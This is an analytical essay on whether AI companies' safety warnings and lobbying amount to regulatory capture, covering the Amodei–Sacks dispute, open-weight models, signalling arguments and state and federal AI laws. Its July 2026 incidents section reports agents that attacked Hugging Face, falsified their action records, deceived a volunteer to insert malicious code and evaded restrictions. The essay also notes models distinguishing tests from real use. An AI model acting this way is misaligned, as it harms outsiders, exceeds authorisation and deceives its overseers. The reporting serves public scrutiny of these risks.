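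Amodei went much further than the order that month in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He said Anthropic had previously asked mainly for transparency because laws written too early might impose useless duties and miss the real dangers. He thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's own Mythos model had made binding rules necessary. He proposed outside tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, backed by the government's power to block a release. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and promptly report serious incidents. He said stricter measures might follow if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft.

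In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*). A second-hand remark that the company denies is poor evidence of its plans. Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and encouraged opposition to data centres. If he is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic too, because it needs data centres as much as its competitors do.

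In a reply on X on August 15, Amodei called it a "false choice" to say that society must either spread AI widely or let regulation concentrate it in a few hands. He argued that fair institutions can spread power, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mobs do. He said Anthropic tried to write proposals that slowed the frontier developers and helped smaller competitors. SB 53 exempted small companies, and the testing Anthropic had recommended to the government was stricter for the most capable models than for those behind them. Anthropic's preferred version of the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* would slow the very best models and leave others free to catch up.

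Sacks replied on August 17 that such an agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the state departments of motor vehicles, which Americans associate with long queues. He wrote that models would wait for approval while China would not adopt the same constraints. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), he also argued that industries with enough money often persuade governments to write the rules they want. Sacks said he considered frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", while Amodei considered it too powerful to distribute.

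They also disagree about what would happen without regulation. Amodei expects AI to concentrate power anyway, because the best models need enormous amounts of computing power. If he is right, leaving the market alone would not prevent the centralisation that Sacks fears. A year earlier, Sacks had described a competitive and decentralised market and listed "vigorous competition" among the reasons why "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune (2025)). If that description is accurate, a badly designed rule could damage a market that works.

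Amodei's claim to be acting against Anthropic's interest also needs qualifying. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August, according to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, so a $10 million compliance bill would be about 0.015% of annual revenue. Its main competitors, OpenAI and Google, would face the same rules. Slower development at the frontier could cost Anthropic far more, but it could also save the leading companies some of the money they use to try to outspend one another.

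### Queues and China

Sacks makes two objections that are hard to reconcile. Regulatory capture would make the rules profitable for Anthropic, whereas losing the race to China would hurt every American developer, including Anthropic. Both could happen if the rules shut out small American firms and slowed the large ones, but Anthropic would then face fewer competitors at home and stronger ones abroad.

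Delay is still a serious problem. Sacks said in August that the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration take years to approve new products (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)). Amodei also complains in the June essay that medicines typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory process. He wants faster approval for drugs that AI helps to discover, but sets no deadline for testing the AI models.

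If Sacks's estimate of the American lead is right, a three-month wait for approval would erase between a third and a half of the lead in publicly available models, unless Chinese companies waited too. The lead in research could shrink less, because a developer could keep training its next model while the last one awaited approval.

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July Sacks pointed to a Chinese model, Kimi K3, that had reached the top of a coding leaderboard, and said the United States was in danger of losing the race. American companies did not yet face mandatory federal testing, so such testing cannot explain how Chinese developers caught up on that measure. Sacks could still argue that requiring it would make the United States more likely to lose.

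Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, replied to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. He conceded that large chains probably find it easier to comply, but said the public is better off with food safety rules. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so his example shows only that regulation and competition can coexist. Kahn also noted that China has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. Sacks, however, objects to models having to wait for approval, which labelling rules do not require.

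### Who is covered and who does the testing

Amodei's defence in August relied partly on revenue thresholds, but his June proposal uses computing power, so it could cover a new company that trained a very large model before it had many customers. If that company had raised $1 billion from investors, the $10 million cost from the earlier example would be 1% of the money raised. The cost would again be half of its revenue if it earned $20 million, but that comparison exaggerates the burden because the company would pay with its investors' money.

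Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, argued in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic can afford complicated compliance but "a ten-person start-up cannot". A start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would not reach the computing threshold, and very few teams of ten could afford to train a model that reached it. Miller's objection applies better to well-funded newcomers. It would also apply to small firms if legislators lowered the threshold.

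Amodei concedes in a footnote to the June essay that safety rules can be wasteful. If a company gives itself a rigid list of safety requirements, he writes, the ones that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of its compliance effort. He adds that a company can change its own rules far more easily than a legislature can change a law. A useless requirement still costs money, so it could keep competitors out without making anybody safer.

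Who does the testing also matters. Amodei would accept either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. In August he also supported a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the American brokerage industry polices itself under government supervision. Sacks called the self-regulation in this plan a "total fig leaf" for a new government regulator. Any such body would need people who understand frontier models, and many of them work for the companies it would test.

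Anthropic would not necessarily be the one to benefit. According to Fortune (2026), the administration has labelled it a "supply chain risk", and Trump has called its staff "leftwing nut jobs". Amodei is asking for a government power that hostile officials could use against his own company's products. He proposes limiting it to four specified dangers and adding safeguards against political favouritism. Without them, a competitor on better terms with the White House could gain more from the system than Anthropic.

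The R Street Institute would leave more of the work to insurers, voluntary standards bodies and other private organisations. It argues that a certifier that approved unsafe models would lose its reputation and then its business, and it mentions credit-rating agencies as a precedent. But before the 2008 financial crisis, the main rating agencies gave high grades to risky mortgage securities while taking fees from the banks that issued them. Private testers, including the organisations Amodei would allow, can also come to serve the companies that pay them.

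### The July letter on open-weight models

Safety rules could still burden open-weight models even if small firms are exempt. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, repair its safeguards or withdraw it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of that control, and users can remove the safeguards. A test applied to both kinds of model could therefore be much harder for open ones to pass. In his June essay, Amodei also proposes requiring developers of advanced models to protect their weights, but he does not explain how a company that publishes them could comply.

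Miller reads the June essay as a call for "open-source restrictions". The essay does not propose any by name, and Miller relies partly on Amodei's earlier Senate testimony that open-source models were "going down a very dangerous path". In August Amodei wrote that he wanted to leave room for open weights, but he also supported the government's reported plans to test open-weight models as they approached the frontier. The best of these models were then only about four months behind closed ones, according to Epoch AI data quoted in aicentral's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. An open-weight developer could therefore lose its lighter treatment just as it became a serious competitor.

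On July 24, 2026, twenty-five companies and organisations published Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing such limits. They argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power. They also defended distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs.

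AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reported that members of Congress had proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also reported that the White House was weighing sanctions on Chinese open-weight developers over alleged theft of American technology.

Google and OpenAI signed the letter over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2 and says Microsoft had "shepherded" the letter. Most of the best-known signatories have a commercial interest in AI.

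| Signatories | What they do | What they gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Dell | Sell chips or servers | Customers who run their own models need hardware |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Google | Rent out computing power and sell AI services | Customers can rent their machines to run free models |
| Palantir, ServiceNow, Box | Sell business software | Cheaper models to use in their products |
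| Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Invest in start-ups | Start-ups can build products without paying for a closed model |
| Mozilla, the Linux Foundation | Promote open software as non-profits | Support for their mission |

The bootleggers-and-Baptists model also fits this coalition. Non-profits that have long defended open software make the principled case, and companies that sell chips and computing power provide much of the money and influence. When models are free, customers have more to spend on the machines that run them. If the government paid for start-ups' computing, some of that money would go to Nvidia and Microsoft.

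The signatories' argument about security does not depend on those interests. They admit that nobody can recall published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face, one of the original signatories, said it had to use a Chinese open-weight model against OpenAI's agents because closed models restricted cybersecurity work. This is good evidence for their argument in cyber defence, where a defender can use a model to find and repair a flaw, but weaker evidence in the case of biological weapons, where Amodei argues that attackers have a strong advantage.

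Self-interest explains some of the signatures better than others. OpenAI and Google signed even though they sell mostly closed models and might have gained from tighter limits on open ones. But both also publish some weights, and the letter did not commit anyone to publishing more. Meta signed three months after releasing its first closed model. Anthropic sells only closed models and did not sign, which is consistent with self-interest, but a company that sincerely feared open weights would not have signed either.

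Sacks and his allies have interests of their own. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out that he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. An investor in start-ups can gain from light rules, just as a large developer can gain from heavy ones. Andreessen's firm was an original signatory of the July letter, and Baker's firm, Atreides Management, is on the longer list of signatories in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). As a presidential adviser, Sacks can also influence the rules in a way that Anthropic currently cannot.

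## The defence of safety warnings

Sacks and his allies may profit from light regulation, but that does not make their objections wrong. Defenders of the safety framing argue that, likewise, a company's financial interest in safety warnings does not make the warnings false. A company that sells fire alarms gains when people fear fires, but the danger of fire is real. Whether developers can lose control of an AI system depends on how the system behaves, which cannot be inferred from Anthropic's revenue.

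This reply works against critics who conclude that a warning is false because it is profitable. It is weaker against the charge that safety talk leaves AI in the hands of a few, because that charge does not depend on motive. To answer that charge, defenders have to show that people outside the companies can detect and study the danger themselves.

### When an interest should lower trust

A warning is weaker evidence of danger when the company issuing it stands to gain from it. Suppose a listener thinks that 10 in every 100 new models are dangerous. A careful company warns about 9 of the 10 dangerous models and, by mistake, about 9 of the 90 safe ones. Half of its warnings are correct, so hearing one should raise the listener's estimate of the danger from 10% to 50%. A company that profits from fear might warn about 90% of its models whatever its tests found, so its warning should leave the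 estimate at 10%.

The second company's warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, so the argument doesn't support a critic who treats Anthropic's commercial interest as a reason to think the danger is small.

A company's interest in a claim matters most when only the company can check it. If outsiders can test a model, their results are better evidence than its maker's statements. But nobody outside Anthropic could have measured how much of its research is now done by AI. The company reports that the share AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. That increase supports Anthropic's warnings about runaway progress and may also impress its investors, so readers should discount the figures until an outsider has examined the data.

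### Warnings from people without a company stake

The governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit commissioned a scientific review of AI risk, whose second edition appeared in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes some harms as already documented, such as fraud and intimate imagery made without consent, and others as uncertain but potentially severe. It also warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

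More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The published list of nominating countries includes China but not the United States. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whose book *AI Snake Oil* criticises exaggerated claims about AI, both took part, although the report does not necessarily represent every contributor's views.

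Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed a draft. This limits the writers' independence only modestly, because they decided which comments to accept. A larger limit is that they depend on the industry for some evidence that only companies hold. For example, they rely on AI companies' own security analyses to show that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks.

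In September, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026) considered a more speculative danger. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* examines what would happen if AI systems took over the research that produces better AI systems. Each generation could speed up work on the next, and years of progress might take months. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the authors. Neither lists a company affiliation, though Bengio leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI.

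Four of the 22 list an AI company as an affiliation: Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Jack Clark and Anton Korinek of Anthropic. The company scientists signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Clark co-founded Anthropic, however, and has a stake in its success even when he signs in a personal capacity. Dawn Song may also have a company post. The paper lists her under the University of California, Berkeley, but the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*, calls her a vice-president for AI research at Meta. Researchers without a company post can have interests too, since their grants and careers may depend on the importance of their subject.

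A reader can examine much of the paper's argument without trusting its authors. The central quantity, *r*, measures whether growth in the research workforce can more than offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI systems did all the research, progress would accelerate when *r* was above 1 and slow when it was below. Chan and colleagues take estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. In their worked example, the quality of AI software first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start.

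The uncertainty is large. For two of the three research areas, the plausible range for *r* extends below 1, which would mean no explosion. The example also assumes that shortages of computing power never slow the research, and the historical estimates may be too high because computing power was growing quickly in the period they cover. A sceptic can dispute these points regardless of who employs the authors.

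It is much harder to check how close companies are to automating all their research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much of the relevant data exists only inside the companies, and suggest mandatory reporting and independent auditors within them. They think the case for such rules is strongest for frontier developers, and warn that badly designed controls could let a government slow every company except one it favours. They also want society to have time to coordinate on slowing or forgoing some capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that safety warnings treat the technology as inevitable.

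Authors who join a paper like this one already agree with its main message, so they are not a representative sample of experts. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a broader survey of people working in machine learning, published in 2018, in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as human extinction. Today's companies may exploit that fear, but they did not invent it. The survey appeared three years before Anthropic existed, and Alan Turing and the mathematician I. J. Good discussed machines designing their own successors in the 1950s and 1960s, when no company could gain from the idea.

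### Two incidents in July 2026

Outsiders can also study real incidents. In July OpenAI tested the hacking ability of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of an error in the test, and they looked for ways to cheat. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

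Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Agents had joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their assigned tasks. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their actions.

The outside review also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

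METR's independence had limits, however. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI requested the review and restricted the dates it covered. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR said that the text noted every important redaction. METR took no fee but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Its researchers left much of the reading to AI agents that they called "often-unreliable". They also admitted worrying that their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again.

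A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* objected to OpenAI taking credit for independence on such terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes, guaranteed by law if necessary. That would be a better model than investigating at the company's invitation.

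The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own test that month. It ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks, giving each agent a security challenge to solve. Testers allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

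| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended.

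The table is a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. AISI also does not know how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise.

This report was embarrassing for AISI, although an institute that exists to find dangers has a reason to publicise them. AISI acknowledged that it had no live monitoring suited to the test and that some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution. In other runs, the agent had everything it needed to succeed by permitted means and still misbehaved.

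The two incidents are strong evidence that capable agents will sometimes deceive or attack outsiders to complete a task, without anyone asking them to. They are weaker evidence for the most extreme warnings, because AISI's agents did not try to break out of the institute's systems, and predicting extinction from cheating on a test is still a long extrapolation. Critics of the companies can use the same facts, because faulty tests, open internet connections and poor monitoring are management failures that ordinary liability and safety engineering already address.

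### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also paused or shelved some valuable work. Axios reported in August that the company had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. In September, after an agent in training got past a restriction on internet access, the company announced a broader pause covering most training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

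Defenders take such acts more seriously than speeches because the acts cost money. The economist Michael Spence described this reasoning in 1973, using the example of education as a signal to employers. A signal is informative if sending it is worthwhile for people who have a quality but not for those who only want to appear to have it. Any company can talk about danger at little expense, so such talk cannot distinguish a frightened company from one that is pretending.

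Suppose a pause costs a company $500 million and might prevent a disaster that would cost it $10 billion. A company that puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects the pause to save $1 billion, so pausing is worthwhile. A company that privately puts the chance at 1% expects to save only $100 million, for a net loss of $400 million. So an observer who sees a company pause can infer that it probably takes the danger seriously.

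Critics answer that OpenAI's pauses were too short to prove much. If a two-week pause cost only $50 million, even the company that saw a 1% chance of disaster would gain from it. The actual cost of the August pause is not public. OpenAI resumed training that autumn after what The Straits Times called a security overhaul, so the pause only delayed its work. Promises to pause prove even less, because a company can drop them, as Anthropic did with an earlier pledge.

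OpenAI also reported its own pauses, and outsiders could not verify how much work had stopped. Press accounts differed on the cause of the September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to the agent that evaded the internet restriction, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier cases in which agents had probed US government websites.

Another answer is that warnings advertise power, because a machine that its makers must restrain sounds worth owning. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI, the same prospect that alarms Chan and colleagues. In the example above, if a $500 million pause also brought $450 million in publicity and goodwill, the company that saw little danger would be $50 million better off. Both kinds of company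 would then pause, so a pause would no longer signal that a company saw serious danger.

Advertising is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because businesses want agents that do what they are authorised to do, and news that this one did not would put them off. But the same concern gives OpenAI an ordinary commercial reason to hold back a faulty product, especially after its agents had attacked another company and exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and investigations. Its actions are good evidence that it found its models hard to control and thought the problem expensive, but not that its leaders fear extinction.

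### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics say warnings about future catastrophe distract from biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted in the 2024 essay *Big bang, low bar*, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss AI's actual risks instead.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in 2024 in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions on a single topic, which was AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not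 affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

The table gives the effect of the headlines about extinction, compared with reading no headlines.

| | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,000 Americans | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | 4,800 Americans |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
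| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (scale of 1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe without making them consistently less worried about immediate harms. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. The only sign of distraction was the May result, which narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and which did not recur in the larger June study. Hoes said in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

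These experiments measured what members of the public thought after reading a few headlines. Legislators hear the same arguments for years, from lobbyists and expert witnesses as well as newspapers. They also have to divide their time between risks. A survey participant can rate two dangers highly, but a committee that spends a day on extinction cannot spend that day on biased hiring software. The first two surveys did ask people to rank risks, which forces some choice, but ranking does not use up money or legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the results leave open the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

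The evidence about institutions is thin and mixed. A committee of Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The International AI Safety Report, however, covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright in 2025 but left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues say their report complements a United Nations panel with a broader remit. Whether the omitted subjects have lost out depends on how much attention that panel gives them.

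The two sets of worries can also support the same laws. A duty to report incidents, for example, could cover both an agent that attacks another company and a chatbot that harms a user. The title of the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* suggests that concern about one danger need not reduce concern about another.

Campaigners for regulation have a practical reason to talk about present harms as well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that communication centred on extinction has not produced sustained public mobilisation. If AI companies talked about extinction to frighten the public into demanding regulation, they chose a relatively weak message.

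## What the companies have lobbied for

Frontier developers are accused of warning about catastrophe to win rules that protect them from competitors. If that is true, they should be lobbying for binding rules. A company that opposes such rules does not fit the accusation, and one that supports them fits it only if the rules would burden its competitors more than itself, which depends on the details of each law.

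Until 2026, most of the large companies opposed strict rules, were slow to accept mild ones or never did, and wanted Congress to override state laws. Anthropic was the main exception.

### Positions on the main laws

The table compares five measures. A threshold in operations is a limit on the number of calculations a developer performs to train a model, above which a rule applies. The "code" in the first row is a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's rules.

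| Measure | Main duty | Threshold | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Andreessen Horowitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024), rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Test models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | 10²⁵ operations | Lobbied to soften it, later signed the code | Signed the code | Lobbied to soften it, later signed the code | Refused to sign the code | Invested in Mistral, which had sought an exemption |
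| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Keep a safety plan and a means of shutdown, hire outside auditors | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Opposed | Qualified support after amendments | Opposed | Opposed | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents | 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Asked that compliance with EU or federal rules count instead | Endorsed | Its trade groups opposed it | Called it a positive step after it passed | Criticised |
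| New York RAISE Act (2025, as amended) | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Supported it once signed | Supported it once signed | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | Opposed |
| Proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | None for companies; states could not enforce most AI laws | None | Wanted federal law to override state laws | Opposed | Lobbied for it | Lobbied for it | Supported |

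SB 1047 is the best test in the table because it was the strictest of the American bills. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes. After Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and narrowed the state's power to sue before a disaster happened, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

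Wiener's next bill, SB 53, relies mostly on disclosure and does not require outside audits. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. The law was easy for frontier developers to follow because most had already published their own safety frameworks.

Alex Bores, then a member of the New York State Assembly, co-sponsored the RAISE Act. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies, which does not fit well with the claim that Anthropic wants to crush them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support.

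California legislators also considered two bills about who should check AI systems. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and would give certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. A company might support SB 813 just for the legal protection, so its support would be weak evidence that it wanted to be regulated.

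### Why a company might support a mild law

A company that dislikes all regulation can still gain from supporting a weak law. If it sees a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $100 million a year, its expected cost is $40 million a year. A mild law costing $10 million a year might satisfy legislators and cut the chance of the strict one to 10%. The expected cost then falls to about $20 million a year, so the company should support the mild law even if it thinks the danger it addresses is imaginary.

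Large companies may also want the law to require what they already do, because such a law saves them from spending more on compliance and forces their competitors to meet the same standard. A former congressional staffer gave this explanation to Wei, Ezell and colleagues for their 2024 paper, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* SB 53 fits the first reason better than the second, because its revenue threshold exempts most smaller competitors from the heaviest duties.

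It is harder to show that support for mild laws has stopped strict ones. In California, Newsom vetoed the strict bill before SB 53 existed. In June 2026, after SB 53 had passed, Anthropic proposed outside tests, with government power to block a model, which goes well beyond anything in the table. A company that had supported SB 53 only to keep stricter rules away would have had no reason to propose this.

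The June proposal is therefore the clearest case of a frontier developer seeking binding rules. It is consistent with both Sacks's charge of regulatory capture and a sincere belief that the models had become more dangerous. But the other companies' records do not support extending the charge to the whole industry.

### Attempts to override state laws

The industry has been more united in wanting a single national standard. In 2025 the House of Representatives put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to keep it, while Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" in *The New York Times*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts.

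The Trump administration then tried other ways to limit state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

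Colorado had weakened its own law by then. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the state's 2024 AI Act. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice. Butler's group said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The White House also intervened in Utah's legislature, where Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed a bill much like SB 53, with the same thresholds and added protections for children who use chatbots. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the White House told the state senate's majority leader in February that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Officials can oppose regulation for their own reasons, so the failure of a safety bill is not in itself evidence of corporate lobbying.

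Congress has moved towards a compromise. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter opposing the suspension. In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. It would stop states from imposing new requirements on these developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

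Under her revision, federal law would set minimum requirements, and states could set stricter ones. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, which a federal ceiling would override. This would let states give the public more protection, but companies would still face different rules in different states.

Companies have a reasonable argument against such differences. Matt Schruers leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers told a panel in December that inconsistent laws could be especially costly for small businesses. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do it. Fiefia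 replied, saying of the proposed freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states can respond to new dangers while Congress does nothing.

Schruers's argument applies better to AI laws in general than to laws on frontier safety. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. A small business may have to deal with several of these laws, but it is exempt from the main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and those two are also very similar. CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

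### OpenAI's request and the White House accord

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would preempt state laws. The request looks more like an attempt to get one predictable law in place of many than an attempt to profit from strict rules. A company that hoped to profit from strict rules would have little reason to stop states from adding stricter ones. The law could still come to protect OpenAI if the company helped set the thresholds its proposal left open.

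On September 29, President Trump signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* describes a pact under which companies police themselves. After a meeting with AI executives, Trump said the industry needed no government guardrails because "they love our country", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*.

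The accord imposes nothing on companies that did not sign it, so it cannot keep smaller competitors out of the market. It could still help the signatories by giving Congress a reason to delay legislation. But the signatures of Anthropic and OpenAI are weak evidence of what the two companies want, because both were asking for binding rules when they signed, and refusing a president's invitation could have hurt them.

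### Money in the 2026 elections

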